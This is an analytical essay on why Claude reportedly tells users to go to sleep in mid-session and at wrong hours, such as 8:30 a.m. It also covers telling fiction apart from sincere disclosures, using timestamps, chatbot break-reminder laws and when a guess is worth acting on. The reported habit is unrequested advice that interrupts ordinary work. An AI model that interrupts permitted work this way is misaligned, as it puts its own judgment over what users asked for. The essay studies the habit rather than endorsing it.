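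The Fortune article *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collected examples from Reddit. One user said Claude often told them at about 8:30 in the morning to get some rest and pick things up again "in the morning". Claude told another user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Some users found the reminders thoughtful and others found them annoying.

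Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained the cause publicly. The Fortune headline suggests even the company doesn't fully understand it. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* claims Anthropic "admits" it comes from overzealous safety training. McAllister's quoted posts don't discuss the cause, so they support neither account.

### How often was the advice wrong?

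The complaints can't show why, because people are more likely to post about absurd advice than sensible advice. Suppose Claude tells 1,000 users to go to bed, 900 at night and 100 in the daytime. If 1% of the night-time group and 20% of the daytime group post about it, there will be 9 posts about night-time advice and 20 about daytime advice. Someone relying on these posts would conclude that Claude is wrong 69% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

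The Reddit posts also leave out most late-night conversations in which Claude never mentioned sleep, because users have little reason to report them.

Claude's bedtime advice is sometimes right, but that doesn't show much skill at inferring the time. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about 11% of ChatGPT conversations took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. If Claude's users keep similar hours, a program that gave bedtime advice at random would be right about 11% of the time, and some of the users who got it at night would be impressed.

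### Concern for users, or for computing power?

One popular theory is that Anthropic trained Claude to look after its users and overdid it. IBM quotes two passages from Anthropic's constitution, a published document that sets out how Claude should behave. In one, Anthropic tells Claude to pay attention to users' wellbeing, and in the other, to avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in the person's interest.

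If this is the cause, we would expect Claude to give other health advice too, and mobilenet.cz does report suggestions to drink water and take breaks. But the theory doesn't explain the timing, because a model trained to encourage sleep can still lack the information that it is 8:30 in the morning.

Quiroz-Gutierrez calls this theory unlikely because Claude has no information about how much someone uses it. This objection is weak because Claude receives the conversation, and training could make it suggest rest in long conversations without any usage data.

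The wellbeing guidance could also reach Claude through the system prompt, but the published prompts don't contain an instruction to recommend sleep. The prompt Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.6 in February includes a rule that Claude should never encourage people to keep talking to it, which might make goodbyes more common. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 lacks that rule, and users reported the same habit in both models, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

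The published prompts are incomplete evidence, because Anthropic uses other versions that it doesn't publish. A developer could avoid this problem by sending a conversation to Claude through the API with no system prompt. If the bedtime advice still appeared, it would have to come from the model's training or the conversation.

A more cynical theory is that Claude sends people away to save computing power. In April, Fortune (2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was running short of it. opcldatabase.pages.dev (2026) describes a Reddit discussion where many people thought the aim was to free up capacity for business customers at peak hours. According to the same page, Anthropic's official position is that the advice is "purely a wellbeing feature", but the page gives no source. McAllister later described the habit as something to fix.

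Quiroz-Gutierrez and Exame both argue against this theory by citing Anthropic's deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. But the deal was still recent in May, and users had been complaining since March, so it is weak evidence of what was happening when the habit began.

A better argument is that Anthropic has more dependable ways to reduce the load. Anthropic reports that on 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code, its programming tool, does before answering, in order to shorten long waits. It reversed the change in April after users objected. Such a change has a predictable effect on every user who keeps the default. Telling people to go to bed reduces the load only if they stop chatting, and many evidently continued the conversation to argue with Claude.

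If the advice were meant to save computing power, Claude should be more likely to give it when Anthropic's servers are busy. Nobody seems to have checked. The posts can't show this, because heavier use at busy times would produce more complaints even if Claude were no more likely to give the advice.

### A phrase that usually comes at the end

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, offered Quiroz-Gutierrez a simpler explanation. Claude has learned from a huge amount of text in which people need sleep and sleep at night, and it may be repeating a phrase that appears in similar situations. For example, people often tell each other to get some rest when a long piece of work reaches a natural stopping point.

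This would explain why the advice can come at any hour. The model would be generating a line that is likely given the earlier conversation, regardless of the actual time.

Saying "get some sleep" therefore doesn't prove that Claude has worked out that it is late. A model that is estimating the hour should stop recommending bed when a user writes "just had breakfast, let's carry on", but one that is repeating a stock farewell may not. Even "for the THIRD time tonight" doesn't show that Claude had estimated the time, since "tonight" is a natural word to use with "go to sleep".

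A model could also give this advice because it wrongly estimates that it's late, perhaps by treating a long transcript as a sign that many hours have passed. To distinguish this from a stock farewell, a researcher could stop the conversation just before the advice and ask the model to estimate the time. If it replies that it can't tell, the advice probably didn't depend on an estimate of the hour. This test isn't conclusive, because a model's answer to a direct question can differ from the estimate it acts on.

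Liphardt's explanation doesn't easily account for when the habit began. Every large language model learns from text about sleep, presumably including the Claude models before 4.6. If the habit really began with the 4.6 models, something else must have changed. Training on wellbeing could have made an old phrase much more frequent, in which case both theories would be partly right.

ChatGPT recently picked up a habit from its training. Exame reports that it began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI traced this to a playful "Nerdy" personality, for which the training had rewarded metaphors about such creatures, and the habit spread to users who had never chosen that personality. OpenAI could find the cause because it had the training records. Anthropic could search its own records for the source of the bedtime advice, but outsiders can't.

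### Running out of room

Leo Derikiants, co-founder of the AI company Mind Simulation Lab, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cause might be that Claude's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, was nearly full. He argues that a model approaching this limit may be more inclined to wrap up with a phrase such as "good night". A Reddit user quoted by IBM similarly suggested that Claude knows a "bloated" chat will lead to mistakes and is too polite to ask for a new one.

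Claude may sometimes have the information this would require. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial comparison of two prompts, includes a budget of 190,000 tokens, but those models are later than the ones in the original complaints. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, another unofficial source, the prompt for Opus 4.6 included a promise of "unlimited context through automatic summarization", which would give the model little reason to tell users to go to bed.

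If the theory is right, the advice should be rare in short conversations. One user quoted by Glitchwire said Claude told them they had "done enough for today" when they were just getting started. That seems to be evidence against the theory, but the user may have been starting the day's work in a conversation that was already weeks old.

### Remarks about being tired

Claude might also be responding to what users say about themselves. According to opcldatabase.pages.dev, Claude replies as a considerate colleague would when it detects signs of fatigue. Of the proposed explanations, only this one makes the advice depend on stated cues, so it is the most relevant to whether a model can infer the time from a user's words.

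*Claude Is Sending Users to Bed Mid-Session. Anthropic Isn't Sure Why* says the opposite, that users weren't complaining of tiredness before Claude told them to rest. Neither page supports its claim with full transcripts, and users may not remember what they wrote two hours earlier.

An old remark could also mislead the model. A user might write "one more bug and then I'm off to bed" at 11:30 p.m., close the laptop, and return to the same conversation at 8:30 the next morning. Without timestamps, nothing in the conversation would show the nine-hour gap, so the model could reasonably tell the user to get some rest and continue in the morning. This fits the 8:30 complaint well, though nothing in the complaint shows that it happened.

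Claude's own earlier advice could have a similar effect, because models tend to continue patterns in their input, including their own replies. Noqta (2026) describes a screenshot from a morning conversation in which several replies in a row ended with lines such as "Now sleep" and "Sleep. For real this time". Copying would explain why Claude repeated the advice, but not why it first gave it.

### Replaying one conversation

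Researchers could test most of these explanations by cutting off a conversation just before Claude gave bedtime advice, changing one thing, and having the model answer again. *DelusionEval* replayed real chat logs in much the same way.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving computing power | Send the same text at busy and quiet times | More advice at busy times |
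| A stock farewell | Replace "perfect, that works" with a new task | Less advice when nothing is ending |
| A nearly full context window | Use models with different limits | More advice from the model with less room left |
| Remarks about tiredness | Delete "I'm exhausted" | Less advice without it |
| Copying earlier advice | Delete the earlier "get some rest" | Fewer repeats |
| An estimate of the hour | State that it is 9 a.m., or 3 a.m. | More advice at 3 a.m. |

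The table leaves out wellbeing training because testing it would require two versions of the model, one with that training and one without, and only Anthropic could make them.

To separate the effect of a full context window from that of a long conversation, a researcher could give the same conversation to models with different context limits. A conversation of 171,000 tokens fills 90% of a 190,000-token window but only about 17% of a million-token window. Adding text to fill one model's window would be a poor test because it also lengthens the conversation, and a model that judges time by length would respond to that too. The models may differ in other ways, so the researcher would also need to compare them on a short conversation.

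The researcher would need to replay each version many times, since the same model can give different replies to the same text. If the advice appeared in 5% of replies to one version and 10% of replies to another, the researcher would need about 430 replies to each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A program could easily collect that many. The conversations should come from several users and include some in which Claude never mentioned sleep. Otherwise, the results would apply only to chats that people complained about.

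### Has Anthropic fixed it?

It isn't clear why Claude did this. In late June, a German news item, *Claude fordert Nutzer auf, schlafen zu gehen* (2026), still described users getting "good night" messages in the middle of the day, but its summary doesn't specify which model sent them or when.

Anthropic uses system prompts to suppress verbal habits. Its prompt for Opus 5 includes an instruction to avoid the word "honestly", and *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) calls the same instruction in a sister model a "hot fix" for a habit that may have been hard to train out. Opus 4.7 is one of the models users complained about, but Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains no such instruction about bedtime, even in the version dated 9 November 2026.

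The fix could be in a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model replied that more instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. McAllister also spoke of fixing the habit in future models, which suggests a change in training that wouldn't appear in any prompt.

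Anthropic's published test results for its models don't settle the question either. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety and abilities, says the model performs similarly to earlier models on prompts about user wellbeing, but a model could do well on such prompts and still tell people to go to bed in the daytime.

Users have tried telling Claude to stop. *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained* claims that one line in the system prompt "reliably silences it", including on the API. PCWorld found that users had mixed results with such instructions.

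The same post claims that Claude is the only major model that interrupts work to suggest bed, but there seems to be no published comparison with other chatbots. Sending the replayed conversations to ChatGPT and Gemini as well would provide one. If they gave the same advice as often, Liphardt's explanation would be more plausible, and something specific to Anthropic would be less likely to be the main cause.

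## How do role-play, fiction and figures of speech mislead?

If Claude's bedtime advice sometimes comes from users' remarks about being tired, a tired character in a story could trigger it too. People write about sleepless nights in novels, games and chats with invented characters. A model that took every such line literally would treat many rested people as exhausted, but it would miss users who really hadn't slept if it treated every line as fiction.

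The table gives six invented messages that all contain the words "I haven't slept in two days". Two of the messages are identical.

| Kind | Message | Text that would settle the reading | What a model loses if it sees only the last few messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | "I haven't slept in two days and my thesis is due Friday" | Earlier questions about the same thesis | Any earlier request to act out a stressed student |
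| Character's line | "Mara sits down on the stairs. I haven't slept in two days." | A plan for a story about Mara, a night guard | The plan, so the second sentence may look like the user's own |
| Pasted text | "I haven't slept in two days, so sorry the invoice is late. Tom" | "Can you help me answer this supplier?" | The request, if the user made it well before pasting |
| Joke | "New puppy! I haven't slept in two days and now speak only in barks" | A remark that the puppy slept from midnight to five | That remark, though the barking is still a good hint |
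| Memory | "So I'm at the border thinking, I haven't slept in two days" | "This was in 2009" | The date, if the user is telling the story over several messages |
| User speaking through a character | "Mara sits down on the stairs. I haven't slept in two days." | Remarks outside the story about the user's own exams and sleepless nights | Those remarks, so only the fiction remains |

A user's plain report of not having slept for two days is evidence that they are short of sleep, but it doesn't show what time it is or that chatting kept them awake. The number may also be inexact, since people say "two days" after two bad nights in which they slept a little.

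Models may not catch this kind of exaggeration. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) found striking differences in how models and people interpret numbers, including exaggerated ones. The models' background knowledge was sound, and the researchers traced the problem to how the models reasoned with it. So a model could know that hardly anyone stays awake for 48 hours and still not suspect that a user who claims to have done so is exaggerating. Newer models may do better.

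The memory would mislead a program that relied on grammar, because the user tells an old story in the present tense. The two messages about Mara are even harder, because no analysis of the words alone could tell them apart. Both readings can also be true at once, if a user who can't sleep invents a character who can't either.

### Taking fiction for fact

No one seems to have published a test of whether models can tell a fictional sleepless night from a real one. The closest evidence comes from Moore and colleagues, whose labelling model had to separate sincere statements from role-play in the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm.

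For each label, the model read one message and the three before it, then scored how well the message matched the label from 0 to 10. The instructions for delusional beliefs excluded figurative, hypothetical, narrative and joking remarks. Those for violent thoughts excluded video games, fiction and role-play. Those for suicidal thoughts excluded past intentions and gave a song lyric about hanging as an example of what not to count. An email meant for somebody else didn't count under any of the labels for users' messages.

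Over three rounds, the team compared the model's labels with their own and revised the instructions. They say it took many revisions to get the model to distinguish "roleplay" from participants' true statements.

Two of the researchers then read every message that the final version had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so 15% and 38% of the flags were wrong. The label for violent thoughts had the higher error rate, although its instructions explicitly ruled out fiction. Violence is common in stories, which may partly explain the difference, but the paper doesn't report how many of the rejected messages were fictional. These percentages can't be applied to remarks about sleep, because suicidal and violent thoughts aren't temporal cues.

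This review covered only flagged messages, so it can't show how many sincere ones the model missed. The random sample of 280 messages gives some idea, but only for all the labels combined. Most human raters saw a match in 25 of those messages, and the model missed six of those 25.

The raters who checked that sample saw only three earlier messages too. If a user had set up a role-play forty messages before, neither the raters nor the model would have seen it, and they could have agreed on the wrong answer. All three raters gave the same verdict on 18 of the 20 messages they checked for suicidal thoughts, but they might have reached different verdicts after reading the whole conversation.

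Moore and colleagues also list examples of remaining disagreements, but only for the labels with the lowest agreement. Nearly all concern the chatbot's messages. In one, the chatbot tells a user they can "blow up fake worlds for fun" and then describes a button that knows when things are real. The model and one of the three human raters took this as encouraging violence. The other two disagreed, and the researchers call the case borderline.

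In another example, the chatbot describes a hypothetical scene in which a woman reads something the user has left for her and offers to help build it. The model apparently counted this as a claim that other people admire the user. It also seems to have taken "Roger that, Commander Data" as an expression of friendship, though the name of a *Star Trek* android may just have been banter. These mistakes resemble taking a character's tiredness for the user's, but none of them involves a user's statement about themselves.

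Alarming words in role-play may be weak evidence about the person typing them. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults chat with role-play characters for a week and used questionnaires to group them by depression, loneliness and social anxiety. OpenAI's moderation tool screened 17,305 exchanges (a user's message and the reply), and two researchers checked those it flagged.

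| Group | Exchanges | Flagged for any reason | Flagged for violence | Flagged for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three questionnaires | 9,211 | 24% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| High on all three questionnaires | 4,012 | 9% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

A program that treated flagged exchanges as a sign of distress would have mostly identified people in the healthiest group. Self-harm flags were the exception, but there were 36 such exchanges in one group and 26 in the other, so a few participants could have produced the difference. The groups may also have chosen different characters, and the chatbot presumably wrote some of the flagged words. The moderation tool had no category for lost sleep, so talk of sleeplessness in role-play could follow either the self-harm pattern or that of the other flags.

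Interpreting pasted text requires what researchers call the use–mention distinction. A person uses a sentence to say something themselves, and mentions it when they quote or discuss it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested models on this distinction with hateful and false statements, including replies that quote such a statement to oppose it. Average error rates were about 12% to 16% for hate speech and 14% to 37% for misinformation, depending on the model.

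Those models are old now, and a user who pastes an email usually makes the purpose clearer than someone arguing online does. A request like "Make this sound less desperate" leaves little doubt that the text is a draft, but it doesn't show whether the user wrote it about themselves. If they did, and they plan to send it tonight, the sleepless nights it describes may be real.

### Taking a true report for play

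OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the opposite mistake. In its example, someone enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they have gone two nights without sleep, realised they are invincible, and can therefore drive around the clock. OpenAI says ChatGPT may not recognise the danger, or may "infer play", and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

A model might make this mistake because the message would suit a superhero game and the user sounds happy. But people in a manic episode can feel energetic on very little sleep, so a cheerful tone doesn't mean the user is joking. A model that treats misery as a sign of sincerity would misread this message.

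OpenAI said it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a user back to reality by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest before any action. The example is hypothetical, and OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often ChatGPT made the mistake or whether the update fixed it.

Users sometimes talk about themselves through fiction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user found it easier to describe their panic in a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone. Another used fictional scenarios to approach painful experiences because the distance made those experiences easier to process.

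These accounts, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers, show that disguised disclosure happens. They can't show how common it is, and neither mentions sleep.

Disguised disclosure makes it hard to write a good rule for excluding fiction. Suppose a researcher adds a label for lost sleep and copies the exclusions Moore and colleagues used for violent thoughts and delusional beliefs. The label would correctly leave out the night guard, the puppy joke and the border crossing. It would also leave out the student speaking as Mara, because that message is fiction by any ordinary definition. Applying the label more accurately wouldn't help, since the model would already be following its instructions.

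Telling the model to treat every character as the user would be no better, because it would keep suggesting rest to a crime writer whose detective can't sleep.

Users can also confuse role-play with real life. One person in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues sometimes had trouble deciding whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. If that user wrote "I was up for two days last week", they could mean it sincerely even if only their character had stayed up.

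*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) tested eight widely used models and found that they had serious difficulty detecting suicidal thoughts that were only implied. This suggests that models often miss a sincere message when the user hints at the problem. The student speaking as Mara is also hinting, but "I haven't slept in two days" is much plainer than most hints, so a model may detect it more easily.

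A model can also fail without treating the user's message as play. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined how eight models answered disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They found the risk in the replies came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, along with refusals to engage. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but it didn't reliably make their replies safer and may have made some riskier.

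If the same is true of remarks about sleep, a model that seems to mistake a true report for play may sometimes just be answering the thesis question and ignoring the rest of the sentence. A researcher could check by asking the model afterwards whether the user had slept. A correct answer would suggest that the model had the information but didn't act on it.

Some classifiers lean towards the harmless reading. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple programs on misogynistic posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. One test hid the slur in each post, so the programs had to use the surrounding words to tell posts that used it from posts that condemned it. The best program recognised all 72 posts that condemned the slur, but it mistook 14 (19%) of the 72 that used it for condemnation. A check that counted only false alarms would have missed those 14 errors. The 19% rate doesn't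 carry over to chatbots inferring sleep, because these programs are far simpler and the subject is so different.

### A sleepless character can still keep the user up

If a model correctly recognises "I haven't slept in two days" as a line from Mara, a character the user is playing, it should not treat the line as evidence about the user's own sleep. Writing the scene still takes the user real time, though. If they have been writing as Mara since noon and it's now 2 a.m., that is prolonged use, even though every remark about time in the conversation is invented.

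The time that passes in a story doesn't help measure how much time has passed for the user. A user can write "three days later" in a second, or spend a whole evening on a conversation that lasts five minutes for the characters.

The amount of text is slightly more useful, because typing takes time. At 40 words a minute, a user would need two and a half hours to type 6,000 words of a story. But as with any transcript, they could have spread the typing over a month or pasted in old chapters.

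Role-play can take up little of a person's day. The study by Deng and colleagues required only about ten minutes of chatting a day. By contrast, one user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues described using a companion chatbot almost daily while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. It is unclear from the account how much of that time the user spent on role-play, but the lost sleep would be a sign of prolonged use even if the user spent all of it that way.

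Fiction also makes "talking all day" weaker evidence of a long sitting. In the earlier calculation, a sitting with this remark had about a 51% chance of being longer than four hours. If fictional characters say it too, and this raises the remark's rate in sittings of four hours or less from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance falls to about 17%.

The table uses the same 10,000 sittings, 200 of them long, and shows what happens if a model tries to filter out the fiction. The error rates are again invented.

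| What the model counts | Long sittings counted | Other sittings counted | Probability that a counted sitting is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere remarks only | 10 | About 10 | About 51% |
| Sincere and fictional remarks | 10 | 49 | About 17% |
| The same, after removing nine in ten fictional remarks | 10 | About 14 | About 42% |
| The same, after also removing one in five sincere remarks by mistake | 8 | About 12 | About 40% |

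The filter reverses most of the drop in probability that fiction caused. It also wrongly discards some sincere remarks, which barely affects the probability because it removes long sittings and other sittings in the same proportion. But these mistakes reduce the number of long sittings the model finds from 10 to 8 out of 200, and a developer who checked only how often the model's warnings were right would hardly notice.

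The table assumes that fictional remarks never occur in long sittings, which is probably wrong if role-play tends to run long. Suppose the fictional version appears in 2% of long sittings and 0.4% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so a model that correctly identifies the line as fiction would raise its estimated probability of a long sitting from 2% to about 9%. A literally false remark can therefore still be weak evidence of long use, because of the kind of conversation it tends to appear in.

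### Reading back, tracking speakers and asking

Reading further back would make most of the six messages clear, because the plan for the story, the date of the memory and the request about the supplier all come earlier. For a researcher, the main drawback is the extra computing. Moore and colleagues gave their labelling model four messages at a time, including the one to be labelled. With 100 earlier messages instead of three, the model would have had to process about 25 times as much text for every label, assuming messages of similar length.

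A chatbot usually receives the earlier conversation, so its difficulty is in using it. Some role-play products seem to lose track quickly. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a Character.AI user complains that the chatbot forgets what happened in the role-play whenever they switch to another character's point of view. The user writes a summary every four messages to remind it.

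Rereading earlier messages can also mislead a model, because a conversation that began as fiction may not have stayed fiction. In the study by Moore and colleagues, one participant became attached to a character while writing a screenplay and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot that played the part. Another came to believe, through discussions of science fiction, that they were a character with supernatural powers. A model that relied on the opening request for a story would have kept treating these users' later statements as part of the fiction.

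Tracking who is speaking would help with character lines and pasted text. The app records whether the user or the chatbot sent each message, but a single message from the user can include narration, lines for two characters and a note to the chatbot. Identifying the speaker has been hard for software even in published novels, which usually have quotation marks. *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (2022) collected 35,978 quotations from 22 novels and found that the systems of the time were far from reliable at this task. Current language models are probably much better, but role-players often leave out the quotation marks.

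Tracking speakers adds a step, and mistakes in that step can cause mistakes in later ones. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* found that when a model mistook a quotation for the writer's own view, it was also more likely to misclassify the message in the next task. Even perfect tracking would only attribute the student's line to Mara, without showing whether it was also true of the student.

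If a user's character, Mara, hasn't slept, a chatbot can ask, "Stepping out of the story for a moment, is it only Mara who hasn't slept, or you as well?" *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes something similar for users who want to check what they are talking to. If a user writes "Out of character" and asks whether the wizard the model is playing is really a bot, the model should leave its role, answer plainly and offer to continue.

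Asking the user interrupts the role-play, usually unnecessarily. If the chatbot asked in every sitting where "talking all day" came up, including the fictional cases, it would interrupt 59 users, 49 of whom had not been chatting for four hours. The question might also put off the people it is meant to help. Someone who can describe their panic only through a character may not want to answer as themselves, and could deny it or leave. A researcher with a saved transcript can't ask the user.

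The wording of the chatbot's question also matters. A user who has been writing as the character Mara for nine hours can truthfully say that they slept well last night, so the chatbot would have to ask how long they have been writing today.

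## When is a clock better than the user's words, and when is a guess good enough to act on?

An app that records when each message is sent can calculate how long someone has been writing as Mara. If the messages run from noon to 2 a.m. without a long break, the sitting has lasted 14 hours, regardless of what Mara says about her night. The calculation also takes little computing power, because ordinary software can subtract one timestamp from another without a language model.

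But a timestamp shows only when a message arrived. A 3 a.m. timestamp looks the same whether the user has been awake since the previous morning or got up at 10 p.m. for a night shift, and it doesn't show whether they have eaten.

Timestamps can mislead even about the length of a sitting. Someone who asks one question every 40 minutes from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. sends 13 messages. If a sitting ends only after a break of more than an hour, those messages count as one eight-hour sitting, though the person may have spent ten minutes chatting. The opposite error occurs when someone spends two hours each on ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI, because each company's records show only two of the six hours.

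The local hour can be wrong too. If a user flies from London to Tokyo in January and their laptop stays on London time, it will show 6 p.m. the day before when it is 3 a.m. in Tokyo.

A user's words can fill any of these gaps if the user happens to mention the missing information, as in "I'm on nights this week", "just landed in Tokyo" or "ChatGPT gave up, so I'm trying you".

### When the two agree, conflict or are silent

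| Clock | User's message | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00, six hours into a sitting | "3 a.m. and I still haven't eaten" | It is late and the sitting is long; only the words show the missed meal |
| 18:00, a few minutes in | "it's 3 a.m. here and I can't sleep" | The time zone is probably wrong, unless the line is fiction or a quotation |
| 03:00, a few minutes in | "just got up, shift starts at four" | Both are right: it is night, and the user is rested |
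| Ten minutes in | "we've been talking all day" | The sitting is short on this service; the rest may have been on another one, or in short visits |
| Six hours in, no long break | "I only just got here" | The sitting is long, unless two people share the account |
| 13:00, a few minutes in | No mention of time or sleep | No evidence of a problem, though the user may have been up all night |
| No timestamps | No mention of time or sleep | Nothing to go on except base rates |

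A chatbot should rely on the clock for the length of a session on one service, because the server records the time and people lose track of it. For sleep, meals and work patterns, it should rely on the user's words, because the clock doesn't record these things. The local hour is less clear-cut, but a user's plain statement about the present is usually better evidence than a device's time zone, since a person awake at 3 a.m. can see that it's dark. If the answer matters, as it would for a dose of medicine, the chatbot should ask.

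A user who writes "it's 3 a.m." has probably just read the hour off the same phone that supplies the app's local time. If the phone is wrong, both times are wrong, so a remark that matches the timestamp does almost nothing to confirm it.

Timestamps and the user's words are most useful together. If the message "it's 3 a.m." has a timestamp, the app can compare the two to correct the time zone, then add the exact elapsed time to get the local time of later messages. A message sent six and a half hours later must have gone out at about 9:30 a.m.

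### Break reminders and the laws behind them

The break reminders that chatbot companies have announced depend on clocks. In December 2024, Character.AI announced that it would notify users after an hour-long session on its platform. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, but did not say how many minutes count as long. Both features may have changed since.

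It makes sense for ordinary software to trigger such a reminder. A simple timer goes off reliably, but TicToc found that models given timestamps often fail to act on them.

California's SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators of some chatbots to remind minors to take breaks. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but not those that only do things like customer service or technical assistance. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must "by default" remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't require break reminders for adults. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog.

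New York's rule is easy to confuse with California's because both set a three-hour interval. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule applies to adults as well as minors and has been in force since 5 November 2025.

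The New York text doesn't mention breaks, though in *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, the Governor's Office presents the notice as a way to interrupt extended use. The notice might do that, but a user who already knows they are talking to software learns nothing from it about the time.

General-purpose assistants may fall outside the New York law, which covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The law firm Nelson Mullins writes in *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* that the law excludes systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

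On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces California's three-hour reminder with default time limits for under-18s that only a parent can change (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). The bill is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

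| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users the operator knows are minors | All users of AI companions | Under-18s; all users if the operator doesn't determine ages |
| What the operator must do | Remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | State that the user isn't communicating with a human | Limit chatting time and provide usage reminders |
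| Interval or limit | At least every three hours | At the start, then at least every three hours | One hour per session, two hours a day |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 July 2027 for the limits |

For the first half of 2027, California would apparently require neither the break reminder nor the time limits. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January but that most of its requirements start on 1 July. The law sets no later date for deleting the old reminder.

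Neither of the California laws defines a "continuing" interaction or a "single continuous usage session", so it is unclear how long a break must last to restart the count. The person who asks a question every 40 minutes would be in one long session with a one-hour cut-off, but would never reach any limit with a 30-minute one. The two-hour daily limit avoids this problem, but it covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child could start again on another company's app.

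These rules also apply regardless of which hours the user is awake. A 15-year-old who chats from 2:00 to 2:50 a.m. every day stays within both of the new California limits. New York has a night-time rule, but it concerns social media. According to The Indian Express, companies there must restrict night-time notifications to users under 18 unless a parent consents.

The time rules all rely on clocks rather than on what users write, but the same laws rely on users' words to detect a crisis. SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis service if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect such expressions. A user who writes "I haven't slept in two days" triggers neither kind of rule, unless they also mention harming themselves.

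### Do reminders change what people do?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether break reminders make chatbot users stop chatting or sleep more. A company could easily run such a trial by showing the reminder to a random half of users after two hours and comparing how long each half continued, including any chats they started elsewhere on the service.

The closest study, *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), tested a different kind of notice. It gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each exchange, a second language model checked the text for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery or overconfidence, and a small label appeared under the chatbot's reply. Users could click the label for an explanation or ignore it.

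Nearly all participants reported being more aware of possible harms from AI, but the researchers found that this didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. None of the 14 categories concerned the time of day or the length of a session. A break reminder could work better because taking a break is more specific than being generally cautious, or worse because stopping is harder than reading a label.

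People may dislike a bare reminder to take a break. *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared several kinds of break, including an interactive augmented-reality story. Participants rated how well the breaks held their attention, giving the story an average of 4.06 and the plain reminder 2.21. Some dismissed the reminder as insufficient, and its countdown often caused what the paper calls "rest anxiety". The study didn't involve chatbots, and participants rated the break itself, so the ratings don't show whether a reminder gets anyone to stop. They do suggest that offering something to do next helps.

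*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study that followed users of AI companions over time, also recommends suggesting breaks, but as a design idea.

### How sure should a chatbot be before it speaks?

Suppose a chatbot has no clock and a user writes "we've been talking all day". Whether it should suggest a break depends on the probability that the suggestion is right and on what each outcome is worth. Let a mistaken remark cost 1, for the annoyance, and a correct one gain 4, compared with saying nothing. If *p* is the probability that the remark is correct, speaking is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

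4 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/(1 + 4) = 20%

In general, a guess is worth acting on when its probability of being right is above loss / (loss + gain), where loss is the harm from a wrong guess and gain is the benefit from a right one. The threshold is well below 50% here because the gain is four times the loss. These values are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own.

For now, the remark counts as correct whenever the sitting has lasted more than four hours. Of the probabilities in the earlier examples, only the 51% for "talking all day" is above 20%. The probability was 17% for the same phrase when it's more common in short sittings, and 6% for "can't sleep".

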